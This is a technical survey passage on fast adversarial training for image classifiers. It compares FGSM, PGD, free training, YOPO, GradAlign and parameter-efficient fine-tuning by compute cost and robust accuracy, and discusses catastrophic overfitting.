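Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, from scratch with plain FGSM at ε = 8. Its accuracies against FGSM and PGD stayed close for more than 20 epochs. Around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

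Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated such a run and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy against PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Someone watching only clean accuracy and accuracy against the training attack would think training was going well.

FGSM's single step can miss the worst perturbation. Suppose that moving a distance t along the FGSM direction raises the loss by 8t − t². The slope at t = 0 is positive, so FGSM with ε = 8 moves to t = 8, where the loss is back to its starting value. PGD with steps of 2 moves to t = 2 and then to t = 4, where the slope is zero and the loss has risen by 16. FGSM training therefore doesn't include the more damaging perturbation at t = 4.

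Training can even bend the loss surface this way, because an update only has to lower the loss at the point FGSM reaches, and bending the surface does that as well as real robustness does. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found direct signs of such bending. Their collapsed model, trained at ε = 8, resisted FGSM steps of size 6 but failed against steps of size 2.

Once the loss surface has curved, minimizing the training loss does little to straighten it. Pan interpolated linearly from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the weights after robustness had collapsed. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this path, but accuracy against PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% in relative terms.

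Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. In their account, FGSM perturbations come to contain a pattern that reveals the correct class, and the network learns to use it. A ResNet-18 they trained with FGSM-RS at ε = 16 ended with 76.62% accuracy against FGSM and 0.00% against PGD-10. Adding a loss term that penalizes patterns shared by perturbations within each class changed these figures to 44.15% and 33.99%. Fine-tuning a collapsed model on clean images helped, but the collapse soon returned.

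### The ε at which robustness collapses

For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM worked up to ε = 6. A random start extended this to ε = 9, but robust accuracy was 0% at ε = 10.

These limits do not hold for other models and training schedules. Salmani and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, with three runs per method, and tested it with PGD-30 and three restarts. Plain FGSM averaged 9.93% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 14.05, consistent with two runs at zero and one near 30%. N-FGSM averaged 31.4% with a standard deviation of 22.2, consistent with one of the three runs collapsing. FGSM-RS reached 43.23% with a learning rate that fell in stages, but 0.0% with one that rose and then fell.

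Harder datasets make collapse more likely. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 10, the ViT-B trained with FGSM-RS had a robust accuracy of 0.03%. Model size may also matter, since Teymourian and colleagues found small vision transformers less prone to collapse. When Salmani and colleagues tried a ViT-S, N-FGSM was the most robust method. These runs all trained the whole network, so they do not show whether freezing most of it makes collapse less likely.

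### A small PGD check each epoch

The simplest safeguard is to set aside some training images and measure accuracy on them against PGD-10 after every epoch. Each image takes ten attack steps and one more forward pass, or 21 units. Checking 1,000 images adds about 9% to the compute for an epoch of FGSM full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and 11% for one with PEFT.

Weaker attacks are not a safe substitute for stronger ones. After the collapse in Pan's run, accuracy against PGD-3 with steps of 2 rose to 86%, even though the model failed against PGD-10. Three such steps change a pixel's value by at most 6, so they may stay within the range of perturbations that the network has learned to resist.

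Pan compared each epoch's result with the best so far. In 600 epochs of healthy runs, the result never fell more than 6.5 points below the best, while the first bad epoch of every collapse was at least 9.6 points below. An alarm at 8 points therefore separates the healthy epochs from the collapses in these runs. In one run, raising the threshold to 10 points delayed the response by one epoch, and the final accuracy against AutoAttack was 7.94% instead of 50.61%.

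The number of images limits how low the threshold can be. At an accuracy of 45%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 images and 3.1 with 250. A check with fewer images would still show a fall to zero, but the start of a collapse could be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

After an alarm, training can return to an earlier checkpoint. Pan instead resets the weights to their running average, which is slower to reflect the change. This worked with a training loss that also keeps the outputs for clean and attacked images close together, but not with plain FGSM, where the average drifted along with the weights. Either kind of backup takes little storage with PEFT, since a copy of the rank-32 LoRA for ViT-B is about 19 megabytes. One of Pan's runs without resets lost its robustness on the test set while accuracy on the PGD-10 check stayed high, so the finished model still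 needs an AutoAttack test.

Teymourian and colleagues also give an earlier warning sign, PertAlign, which is the cosine between the input gradient from the attack and the one from the update's backward pass. It is close to 1 when the loss surface is nearly linear, and in one run it began to fall about 50 batches before accuracies against FGSM and PGD visibly separated. It takes almost no extra compute for full fine-tuning, or for PEFT with trainable parameters in the lowest layers, because the update already runs backward through nearly the whole network. Linear probing would need an additional Bx, which raises an FGSM step from 3 units to 4.

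### "Free" adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" adversarial training in 2019. It takes the pixel gradient and the weight gradients from the same backward pass:

1. Run the current batch with its perturbation forward and backward once, computing both kinds of gradient.
2. Use the pixel gradient to change the perturbation by a step of size ε, and clip it.
3. Use the weight gradients to update the parameters.
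4. Repeat on the same batch m times, then carry the perturbation over to the next batch.

Training runs for 1/m as many epochs to keep the total number of passes unchanged. Each update takes F + Bx + Bw, or 3 units, the same as in ordinary full fine-tuning.

"Free" training combines well with PEFT in terms of compute. Freezing the backbone removes Bw from every pass, so with PEFT throughout the network, the compute per update falls by a third, to 2 units. For PGD-7, the saving is about 6%. An attack step alone already requires F + Bx, so updating the few trainable parameters at the same time adds almost no compute.

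Much less of the advantage remains with linear probing. "Free" training also takes 2 units of compute per update here, twice as much as an ordinary forward pass, and it still cannot reuse stored features. With LoRA, BA changes after every pass, so a program can no longer add BA to W₀ once and then run several attack steps at the backbone's original speed.

In tests by Wong and colleagues, "free" training with m = 8 reached 46.18% in 20.9 minutes, while FGSM-RS reached 46.06% in 12.2 minutes. "Free" training took longer because it needed more updates, even though each one took less compute. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that "free" training can also collapse at larger ε.

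### Repeating only the first layer

YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once"), also from 2019, exploits the fact that the perturbation enters the network through its first layer. A full pass gives g₁, the gradient at that layer's output. The program then holds g₁ fixed and takes n small attack steps that recompute only the first layer's part of the chain rule:

∇ₓL ≈ J₁(x_t)ᵀ g₁

J₁ contains the derivatives of the first layer's output with respect to the pixels. After n steps, another full pass refreshes g₁. YOPO also collects weight gradients during its m full passes and applies them together at the end, so the cost is

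T = m(F + Bx + Bw) + mn(F₁ + Bx₁)

where F₁ and Bx₁ are the first layer's shares. In a ViT-B with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, these are less than 1% of the whole. Five full passes cost about 15 units in full fine-tuning and 10 in PEFT, since freezing removes Bw from each pass.

YOPO has an additional problem with vision transformers. Their first layer, the patch embedding, is linear, so J₁ is a constant matrix and every repeated step has the same direction. The repeats therefore achieve no more than one larger step. To get new information, the program would also have to repeat the first transformer layer, which takes about a twelfth of the compute of a full attack step each time. Even for convolutional networks, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) judge the resulting attacks to be weak in *Fast Propagation is Better*, because part of the gradient comes only from the first layer.

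### Reusing perturbations from earlier epochs

An image's worst perturbation often changes little from one epoch to the next. The method ATTA therefore saves each attacked image and starts the next epoch's attack from it. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, give the rule for epoch j as

x^(j) = Π( x^(j−1) + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x^(j−1), y)) )

An attack can save each image's perturbation and update it with one step per epoch. This takes as much compute as FGSM, but the perturbation accumulates steps over the epochs. If training crops or flips images at random, the program has to shift or flip the saved perturbation in the same way.

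Storing the perturbations for CIFAR-10's 50,000 images in 32-bit format takes 0.57 GiB, nearly as much as the 0.58 GiB that LoRA saved on the parameter side in the ViT-B runs of Wang and colleagues. If the attack works on images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, the perturbations take 28 GiB. Storing them in 8 bits reduces this to 7 GiB, and they can stay in ordinary computer memory because each batch needs only its own perturbations. Freezing the backbone does not reduce this storage.

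Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, measured the GPU memory of more than 20 fast methods. On CIFAR-10, FGSM-PGI, which starts from the accumulated results of earlier epochs, needed 2.54 GB, while FGSM-RS, which uses a random start, needed 1.39 GB. On TinyImageNet, they needed 18.57 GB and 4.56 GB. The difference is about the size of two full sets of perturbations on CIFAR-10 and three on TinyImageNet. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) prefers random starts because they need less memory.

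A program can also skip the attack in some epochs. Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, trained the language model BERT and found that 77% to 97% of a perturbation's numbers kept their sign from one epoch to the next. One version of their method therefore renews each perturbation only once every I epochs, at an average cost of

T = (F + Bx)/I + U

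At I = 5, this is 3.4 units for full fine-tuning and 2.4 for PEFT. Freezing the base weights now saves 29%, because the update accounts for most of the compute. Between attacks, the model trains on old perturbations that it may already have learned to resist. Image perturbations may also become outdated faster than those in BERT.

### Keeping the loss surface straight

GradAlign, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, targets the cause of the collapse directly. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

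λ · [1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))]

where η is random noise within ε and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the two gradients point in the same direction, as they would on a linear surface.

Minimizing it is expensive because the penalty itself contains gradients, so the program has to differentiate through a backward pass. Each of the two gradients takes F + Bx to compute. Differentiating through that computation takes another two matrix products per layer for the activations, plus two more for the weights if they are trainable. If the attack's gradient serves as one of the two, full fine-tuning costs

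- 4 units for the two gradients
- 8 units for differentiating through them
- 3 units for the ordinary update

for a total of 15, or five times ordinary training. Huang and colleagues also put GradAlign at about five times. With PEFT throughout the network, the same count gives 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 units. Freezing saves a third, but the step still costs 2.5 times as much as FGSM with PEFT. The program also has to keep the intermediate results of both gradient computations, which adds to peak memory.

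Changing the step size is a much cheaper remedy. Huang and colleagues noticed that images with large gradients were the first to show a distorted loss surface. Their method, ATAS, gives each image its own step size,

α_i = γ / (c + √v_i)

where v_i is a running average of the squared length of that image's gradient, and γ and c are constants. The attack already computes this gradient, so ATAS needs no extra passes and costs the same as ATTA, including the storage.

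SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, uses one step size for the whole batch and adjusts it during training. Let g be the attack's gradient, p its sign and g′ the pixel gradient from the update. The ratio pᵀg′/‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g, equals 1 if the surface is linear and falls as it bends. With v as a running average of this ratio, the largest step for the next batch is

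α* = min(2ε, 5.1/(1 − v))

in units of 1/255, and 2ε if v reaches 1. At ε = 8, steps begin to shrink when v falls below 0.68. Each pixel then takes a random step between 0 and α*.

On PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, a small convolutional network had 35.54% accuracy against AutoAttack at ε = 8 when trained with SORA and 1.90% when trained with N-FGSM. Teymourian and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset, which matters because searching for settings can use more compute than a fast attack saves. Like PertAlign, SORA needs an additional Bx only for linear probing.

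### Attacking through part of the network

The compute for an attack step also falls if the images pass through fewer layers. Jia and colleagues randomly leave out some of the network's repeated blocks at each training step, then run both the FGSM attack and the update on what remains. The finished model uses all the blocks. If a share s remains, a training step costs

T = s(F + Bx + U)

Training took 70% as long as with FGSM-RS. This would correspond to s = 0.7, which would reduce the total from 5 units to 3.5, or from 4 to 2.8 with PEFT. Missing blocks may harm a frozen backbone more, since most of its weights cannot adapt. Attacking through the smaller network but updating the full one would avoid training on incomplete features, and would take 3.4 units with PEFT.

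Salmani and colleagues designed Blacksmith for vision transformers. At each training step, it randomly chooses between two procedures. One runs FGSM and updates the whole network. The other runs PGD-2 through only the first seven of ViT-B's 12 layers, passing their output straight to the classification layer to get a gradient, and then updates the first six layers using the full network.

The PGD-2 procedure takes 2.3 units for the attack and 2.5 for the update, and the total of 4.8 is slightly less than FGSM's 5. When most weights are already frozen, updating only half the layers no longer saves weight gradients, and the total is 4.3 units, compared with 4 for FGSM. In full fine-tuning at ε = 8, the version with random starts averaged 44.47%, close to PGD-2's 43.51%, and took 29% less time. It did not collapse in any run, even at ε = 16.

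Attention-guided adversarial training (AGAT), from 2022, keeps all the layers but removes some of the image tokens that receive the least attention at each one, so later layers process shorter sequences. If every layer passes on 90% of its tokens, the 12 layers of ViT-B process about 60% of the usual number on average. This reduces the compute for FGSM from 5 units to about 3 for full fine-tuning and from 4 to about 2.4 for PEFT, or slightly less because attention compute falls faster than the number of tokens. Activation memory falls too, including the part that an attack needs even when the backbone is frozen.

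Dropping tokens between layers still lets the attack change every patch, because attention has already mixed information from all the patches into the remaining tokens. Dropping a patch before the first layer would leave its pixels with no gradient.

### Perturbing a hidden layer instead of the pixels

Attacking a hidden layer shortens the backward path. If the perturbation enters after the sixth of 12 layers, the lower half needs only one forward pass per batch, and each attack step takes 1 unit of compute instead of 2. With PEFT only in the upper half, a PGD-7 training step takes 0.5 + 7 + 1 = 8.5 units instead of 16. If the lower half is entirely frozen and the images do not change between epochs, the program can store the lower half's output and reuse it, as in ordinary linear probing.

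Perturbing hidden activations instead of pixels trains the model against a different threat. A limit on changes to activations does not correspond to a limit on changes to pixels. It may allow activations that no small change to an image could produce, and exclude some that a small change could produce. Robustness to hidden perturbations is therefore weak evidence of robustness to pixel attacks, which has to be tested directly.

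Words cannot change by small amounts, so there is a practical reason to move the attack away from the input in text models. Yang and colleagues perturb BERT's word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, and test the model against attackers who replace words or characters. Embeddings lie at the bottom of the network, so each attack step still has to run through nearly all of it. Most of the saving comes from taking one attack step instead of several.

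### Cost and robustness compared

The table gives the compute per weight update, counting F, Bx and Bw as one unit each. The methods need different numbers of updates, so the figures do not directly give total training time.

| Attack | Full fine-tuning | PEFT throughout the network | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| PGD-2 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| FGSM, FGSM-RS, N-FGSM, ATTA, ATAS | 5 | 4 | 3 |
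| SORA | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| "Free" | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| YOPO, five full passes | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Perturbations renewed every five epochs | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| FGSM and update through 70% of the layers | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| FGSM with 60% of the tokens | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Pan and Yao's benchmark compares the robustness of many of these methods under the same conditions. They trained small ResNets from scratch for 100 epochs at ε = 8, averaged the weights during training and kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. Plain FGSM scores above zero because of this checkpoint selection.

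| Method | Minutes on CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33 | 37.28% | 14.87% |
| FGSM-RS | 32 | 43.09% | 16.33% |
| N-FGSM | 32 | 47.77% | 18.79% |
| "Free" | 33 | 44.34% | 13.51% |
| GradAlign | 94 | 47.99% | 17.87% |
| FGSM-PGI | 44 | 49.89% | 19.55% |
| LIET | 43 | 49.99% | 19.88% |
| Multi-step PGD | 117 | 50.49% | 19.77% |

LIET, a 2025 single-step method that removes label information from the attack, nearly matched multi-step PGD in little more than a third of the time, without the storage that FGSM-PGI needs. N-FGSM was faster still but lost two to three points on CIFAR-10. GradAlign took almost three times as long as N-FGSM for about the same robustness.

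In Pan's later tests with the same protocol, the method that resets weights to their average reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10 and did not collapse in any of four runs. It took 1.05 hours, compared with about 2 hours for multi-step PGD.

These rankings come from convolutional networks trained from scratch, and they can transfer poorly. N-FGSM, one of the best low-compute methods in the benchmark, apparently collapsed in one of three ViT-B runs by Salmani and colleagues. For a pretrained vision transformer, a single-step attack with a PGD-10 check is therefore a reasonable first attempt, with PGD-2 as the fallback. With PEFT, PGD-2 takes 6 units, compared with 16 for PGD-7. PGD-2 was stable for ViT-B at ε = 8, but its results at ε = 16 suggest that one run in three collapsed, so it needs the same check.

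## Combining a cheap attack with few trainable parameters

Replacing PGD-7 with FGSM makes adversarial fine-tuning of a Swin-B about 3.5 times as fast. Training adapters instead of the whole backbone makes it 1.02 times as fast. Together the two changes make it 4.1 times as fast, because the time saved by freezing the backbone is a larger share of a shorter run. When fine-tuning starts from a robust checkpoint, using FGSM instead of PGD-7 lowers robust accuracy by one or two percentage points. There is much less evidence for ordinary checkpoints, and it is less encouraging.

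### The combined saving in time

The table uses the 40-epoch Swin-B runs on Caltech256 from the section on compute. The last column compares each run with full fine-tuning without an attack, which took 135.6 minutes.

| Attack | Trained parameters | Minutes | Speed relative to PGD-7 with full fine-tuning | Time relative to ordinary full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | All | 810.3 | 1 | 6.0 |
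| PGD-7 | Adapters | 796.4 | 1.02 | 5.9 |
| PGD-7 | BitFit | 779.0 | 1.04 | 5.7 |
| PGD-7 | Classification layer | 718.9 | 1.13 | 5.3 |
| FGSM | All | 231.4 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| FGSM | Adapters | 198.3 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| FGSM | BitFit | 199.6 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| FGSM | Classification layer | 139.8 | 5.8 | 1.03 |

The time saved by the two changes is additive. Switching full fine-tuning from PGD-7 to FGSM removes six attack steps and saves 578.9 minutes, and linear probing saves about 91 minutes on the updates. Subtracting both from the 810.3 minutes that full fine-tuning with PGD-7 took leaves 140 minutes, which is almost exactly what FGSM with linear probing took. The 91 minutes are 11% of the PGD-7 run but 40% of the FGSM run, so the combined speed-up is 5.8 times, more than the 4.0 times found by multiplying the separate speed-ups.

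The cost formula predicts these speed-ups well. At equal unit costs, it gives 3.4 for FGSM alone, 4.3 for FGSM with PEFT, and 5.7 for FGSM with linear probing. With PGD-2 in place of FGSM, it gives 2.4, 2.8 and 3.4.

Most of the combined time saving still comes from the attack. FGSM with adapters saves 612 minutes, and FGSM alone saves 579. The attack is therefore the better thing to change in an existing PGD-7 program if there is time for only one change.

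FGSM with linear probing takes about as long as ordinary full fine-tuning, so a team with enough compute for full fine-tuning can also train a robust model this way. It still takes 3.3 times as long as ordinary linear probing, and far longer than linear probing on stored features.

FGSM takes less time than PGD-7 but has the same peak memory, and Wang and colleagues point out that fast attacks alone don't solve the memory problem of large models. PEFT does reduce memory use, so it may be worth using when a GPU has too little memory, even where it saves little time.

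### Robustness with both savings

Zhao and Bagchi compared FGSM and PGD-7 on five datasets, using four fine-tuning methods and two backbones, Swin-B and ViT-B/16. They used FGSM without a random start. The table shows Swin-B's robust accuracy against PGD-10 at ε = 8 after FGSM training. The brackets show the change, in percentage points, from PGD-7 training with the same trainable parameters.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | BitFit | Adapters |
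|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 50.13% (−0.11) | 52.21% (−1.22) | 55.50% (−1.92) | 56.86% (−0.92) |
| Stanford Dogs | 23.82% (−0.66) | 33.37% (−0.78) | 35.86% (−1.32) | 34.95% (−1.82) |
| Oxford Flowers | 47.37% (−1.06) | 40.38% (−1.25) | 48.76% (−0.94) | 48.71% (−1.14) |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.60% (−2.48) | 32.46% (−2.73) | 52.29% (−0.42) | 56.21% (−2.67) |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.74% (−0.43) | 23.42% (−1.33) | 33.01% (−2.27) | 34.55% (−2.35) |

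The average loss was 1.39 points for Swin-B and 1.85 for ViT-B, while clean accuracy rose by 1.21 and 1.27 points, respectively. Zhao and Bagchi tested ε = 4 only on Swin-B, where the average loss was 0.39 points and FGSM was slightly ahead on Stanford Dogs.

Freezing the backbone did not make FGSM a better substitute for PGD-7. Averaged over the five datasets, switching from PGD-7 to FGSM lowered Swin-B's score by 0.9 points with full fine-tuning, 1.4 with BitFit, 1.5 with linear probing and 1.8 with adapters.

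FGSM with adapters is faster than PGD-7 with full fine-tuning, and it had higher robust accuracy on three datasets, by 6.6 points on Caltech256, 10.5 on Stanford Dogs and 0.3 on Flowers. It was 1.6 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 3.9 lower on CIFAR-10. The gains come from the choice of which parameters to train, since adapters also did better than full fine-tuning on those three datasets when both used PGD-7.

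On CIFAR-10, FGSM with full fine-tuning is a better compromise than FGSM with adapters. It took 17% longer but was 1.4 points more robust. On Flowers, adapters needed twice as many epochs as the other methods, so FGSM with adapters was only 2.0 times as fast as PGD-7 with full fine-tuning. FGSM with BitFit was 4.0 times as fast and equally robust.

A PGD-10 test can overstate robustness, so Zhao and Bagchi also ran AutoAttack on 1,000 random test images from each of two datasets. These are the averages over the four fine-tuning methods:

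| Dataset and ε | PGD-7 training | FGSM training |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Dogs, ε = 4 | 49.7% | 49.6% |
| Stanford Dogs, ε = 8 | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Oxford Flowers, ε = 4 | 58.6% | 58.1% |
| Oxford Flowers, ε = 8 | 41.5% | 41.1% |

AutoAttack found no collapse that PGD-10 had missed. The largest loss from using FGSM was 2.7 points, for BitFit on Flowers at ε = 8, while full fine-tuning did slightly better with FGSM in all four cases. With 1,000 images, each accuracy has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so the differences between individual methods are uncertain. The AutoAttack tests also did not include CIFAR-10, where FGSM lost the most against PGD-10.

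The PGD-10 figures come from the best epoch of each run, chosen by robust accuracy on the test set. This slightly inflates the figures for both attacks. It could also hide a collapse late in training, although the published training curves for Caltech256 show none at ε = 4 or 8. A user without a labelled test set would need to hold out training images to choose the epoch.

### How large ε can be

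Catastrophic overfitting is the main risk of training with FGSM. To find out when it happens in fine-tuning, Zhao and Bagchi trained Swin-B on Caltech256 at increasing values of ε. Catastrophic overfitting began at ε = 12 with full fine-tuning, 16 with adapters and 24 with BitFit. It did not occur with linear probing even at 32, the largest value tested.

They suggest that a robust checkpoint gives training a good starting point, which would explain why even full fine-tuning is stable at ε = 8. They also suggest that training few parameters limits how far the features can change, which keeps the model away from the degenerate solutions behind the collapse.

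The second reason is easiest to see in linear probing, where the backbone's features are a fixed function of the image and training only changes how the classification layer weighs them. Training therefore cannot change the features so that FGSM misses the worst perturbation. The results for the four methods fit this explanation, since methods with fewer trainable parameters stayed stable up to a higher ε. However, these results come from only one backbone and one dataset.

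The evidence for the first reason is weaker because the comparison model differed in architecture as well as starting point. Zhao and Bagchi trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with FGSM at ε = 8, and it ended with almost no robustness to PGD. They used a ResNet because a transformer trained adversarially from scratch on CIFAR-10 had reached only 26% training accuracy after 40 epochs.

Even when FGSM training is stable, it can produce a much less robust model than PGD-7 training. The table gives the best-epoch robust accuracy after FGSM training at large ε, with the PGD-7 result in brackets. Both were tested with PGD-10 at the same ε.

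| ε | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | BitFit | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 37.67% (40.90%) | 41.54% (46.06%) | 39.43% (44.97%) | not reported |
| 16 | 24.45% (34.45%) | 26.87% (37.14%) | 24.14% (35.36%) | 27.23% (31.07%) |
| 24 | 9.10% (2.94%) | 5.93% (25.73%) | 9.13% (23.69%) | 11.94% (17.84%) |

With FGSM at ε = 16, BitFit lost 11.2 points without overfitting, while full fine-tuning overfitted and lost 10.0 points. Zhao and Bagchi attribute such gaps to the strength of the attack. They found that as ε grows, the cosine similarity between FGSM and PGD-7 perturbations of the same images falls, and so does the loss that FGSM causes relative to PGD-7. A single step therefore finds the worst perturbation less often as the step gets larger.

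Using a weaker attack matters little at the usual ε of 4 or 8. At larger ε, PEFT reduces the risk of collapse but does not make up for the weaker attack, so a few PGD steps are worth the extra time.

### Random starts and GradAlign

Training from scratch with FGSM usually requires protection against collapse. Zhao and Bagchi tested two protections on Caltech256 at ε = 8, again with Swin-B and all four fine-tuning methods. Plain FGSM averaged 53.68% robust accuracy in 191.8 minutes. Adding a random start gave 53.28% in about the same time. GradAlign, which penalizes differences between nearby gradients, gave the same accuracy as plain FGSM but took 289.8 minutes, 51% longer.

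GradAlign adds a suspiciously short 97 to 100 minutes to every fine-tuning method, about the same as one attack step. By the count in the section on attacks, it should add ten units to full fine-tuning, the equivalent of five attack steps, because the program has to differentiate through the gradients in the penalty. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, GradAlign did take almost three times as long as FGSM.

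These runs took about as long as a program would if it computed the second gradient but never differentiated through the penalty. In that case, the penalty would not affect the weights. The timings alone cannot prove that this happened, but they make the result weak evidence about GradAlign. The practical advice is the same either way, because plain FGSM was already stable in this setting.

### Robust linear initialization with FGSM

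Hua and colleagues train the classification layer by adversarial linear probing before fine-tuning the model, a method called robust linear initialization (RoLI). It needs two adversarial training runs, so a faster attack saves time in both. Zhao and Bagchi tried all four combinations of attacks on Stanford Dogs, with full fine-tuning of Swin-B as the second stage. They measured robust accuracy against PGD-10.

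| Attack in the first stage | Attack in the second stage | Minutes | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | PGD-7 | 749 | 64.64% | 36.56% |
| PGD-7 | FGSM | 465 | 64.63% | 35.47% |
| FGSM | PGD-7 | 466 | 65.73% | 37.35% |
| FGSM | FGSM | 182 | 64.56% | 35.34% |

Using FGSM in both stages cut the time from 749 to 182 minutes and lowered robust accuracy by 0.1 points at ε = 4 and 1.2 points at ε = 8. PGD-7 did not help in the first stage, so if there is time to use it in only one stage, that should be the second.

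RoLI greatly improved full fine-tuning on this dataset. With FGSM and a randomly initialized classification layer, full fine-tuning had reached 41.25% at ε = 4 and 23.82% at ε = 8.

However, a single FGSM run with fewer trainable parameters did at least as well. At ε = 4, linear probing alone reached 68.99% in 69 minutes, so the second stage of RoLI lowered robustness. At ε = 8, BitFit alone took 98 minutes and reached 35.86%, slightly more than RoLI with FGSM in both stages.

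RoLI makes more sense where full fine-tuning has a real advantage. On CIFAR-10 with PGD-7, Hua and colleagues used it to raise the robust accuracy of full fine-tuning from 59.12% to 60.85%. Summing Zhao and Bagchi's separate CIFAR-10 timings gives about 26 hours for RoLI with PGD-7 and 6.3 hours with FGSM. The FGSM version's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is unknown.

Training the classification layer without attacks worked fairly well on Caltech256 but helped little on CIFAR-10. Full fine-tuning then reached 59.34% on CIFAR-10, only 0.2 points more than with a random start, so most of the gain on that dataset comes from using the attack in the first stage.

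### Ordinary checkpoints and LoRA

Zhao and Bagchi started only from backbones adversarially trained on ImageNet at ε = 4, and they did not test LoRA. Both gaps matter because most published models were not adversarially trained and LoRA is one of the most common PEFT methods.

Ordinary checkpoints may well give worse results. PEFT methods were already less robust when trained from such checkpoints with PGD-7, and FGSM, a weaker attack, is unlikely to do better. FGSM training may also be less stable. When Salmani and colleagues fine-tuned a whole ViT-B on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM, robust accuracy averaged under 10%, while Zhao and Bagchi reached 57.09% with the same kind of backbone, dataset and ε.

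Yuan and colleagues provide the most direct test of a faster attack combined with LoRA from an ordinary checkpoint. They combined LoRA and FullLoRA with AGAT, which drops the image tokens that receive the least attention. These are their results for ViT-B on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at ε = 8:

| Method | Hours | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 11.17 | 82.83% | 48.26% |
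| FullLoRA | 8.39 | 87.16% | 46.97% |
| AGAT with full fine-tuning | 5.76 | 87.42% | 42.86% |
| AGAT with LoRA | 3.81 | 86.34% | 39.68% |
| AGAT with FullLoRA | 3.93 | 89.47% | 41.03% |

AGAT with FullLoRA was 2.8 times as fast as full fine-tuning but lost 7.2 points of robust accuracy. AGAT alone accounted for 5.4 of these points. Adding FullLoRA to AGAT saved another 1.8 hours, or 32%, and lowered robust accuracy by the other 1.8 points. The combined loss was 5.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.7 on Imagenette.

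The rise in clean accuracy suggests that dropping tokens weakened the training attack. With FGSM on Swin-B, clean accuracy also rose as robustness fell, but both changes were much smaller.

The attack used with AGAT was probably not single-step. AGAT reduced the time of full fine-tuning to 52%, roughly what dropping tokens from PGD-10 would do, whereas FGSM should have reduced it to about 22% (5 units out of 23). Dropping tokens therefore saved less time and lost more robustness than FGSM did from a robust checkpoint, but the starting points differ, so the comparison does not show how FGSM would have done here. Part of FullLoRA's time saving, like that of LoRA alone, may also come from attack code that computes unnecessary weight gradients.

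Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025) tested LoRA with a single attack step in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*. They started from an ordinary CLIP model and trained rank-2 LoRA matrices in its image and text encoders, using at most 16 labelled images per class. They varied the number of attack steps per weight update from one to ten.

With 16 images per class and a ViT-B/16 image encoder, robust accuracy without adversarial training averaged 10.0% over eight datasets against PGD-20 at ε = 2. Adversarial training raised this to 39.0% with one attack step, 51.9% with two and 62.4% with four. By the cost formula, training with LoRA takes about 4, 6 and 10 units of compute, respectively, so the second step increases compute by half and robust accuracy by 13 points.

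The gap between one step and several is far larger than in Zhao and Bagchi's experiments, but Ghiasvand and colleagues did not use FGSM. As they write the algorithm, each step averages the gradient over the batch and makes a small change to one shared perturbation, which carries over to the next batch. A single step may barely change the perturbation, whereas FGSM changes every pixel by the full ε. They give no training times and do not use AutoAttack.

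Neither of these studies tests FGSM with LoRA starting from an ordinary checkpoint. Wang and colleagues discuss fast attacks and PEFT as two separate ways to make adversarial training more efficient, but do not combine them. Their method, SAFT, does not make the update faster, so combining it with FGSM would save no more time than FGSM alone.

Raising ε gradually could help an ordinary checkpoint and saves compute. Ngnawé and colleagues train without attacks for the first 12 of 50 epochs, then raise ε linearly until epoch 37. At a target ε of 8, this improved accuracy under attack in 28 of 30 combinations of backbone and dataset. Skipping the attack for 12 epochs lowers the average compute for PGD-7 with full fine-tuning by 20%, from 17 units to 13.6.

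Increasing ε gradually is important. When ε jumped directly from 0 to the target, validation accuracy dropped to its initial level and usually did not recover.

The schedule might suit FGSM particularly well, since a single step comes closest to PGD when ε is small. Training could use FGSM until ε reaches 4 and PGD-7 after that, which would lower the average to about 10.6 units for a target of 8. However, Ngnawé and colleagues used seven attack steps throughout, and they list LoRA among the open questions.

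### Planning a run with 12 GPU-hours

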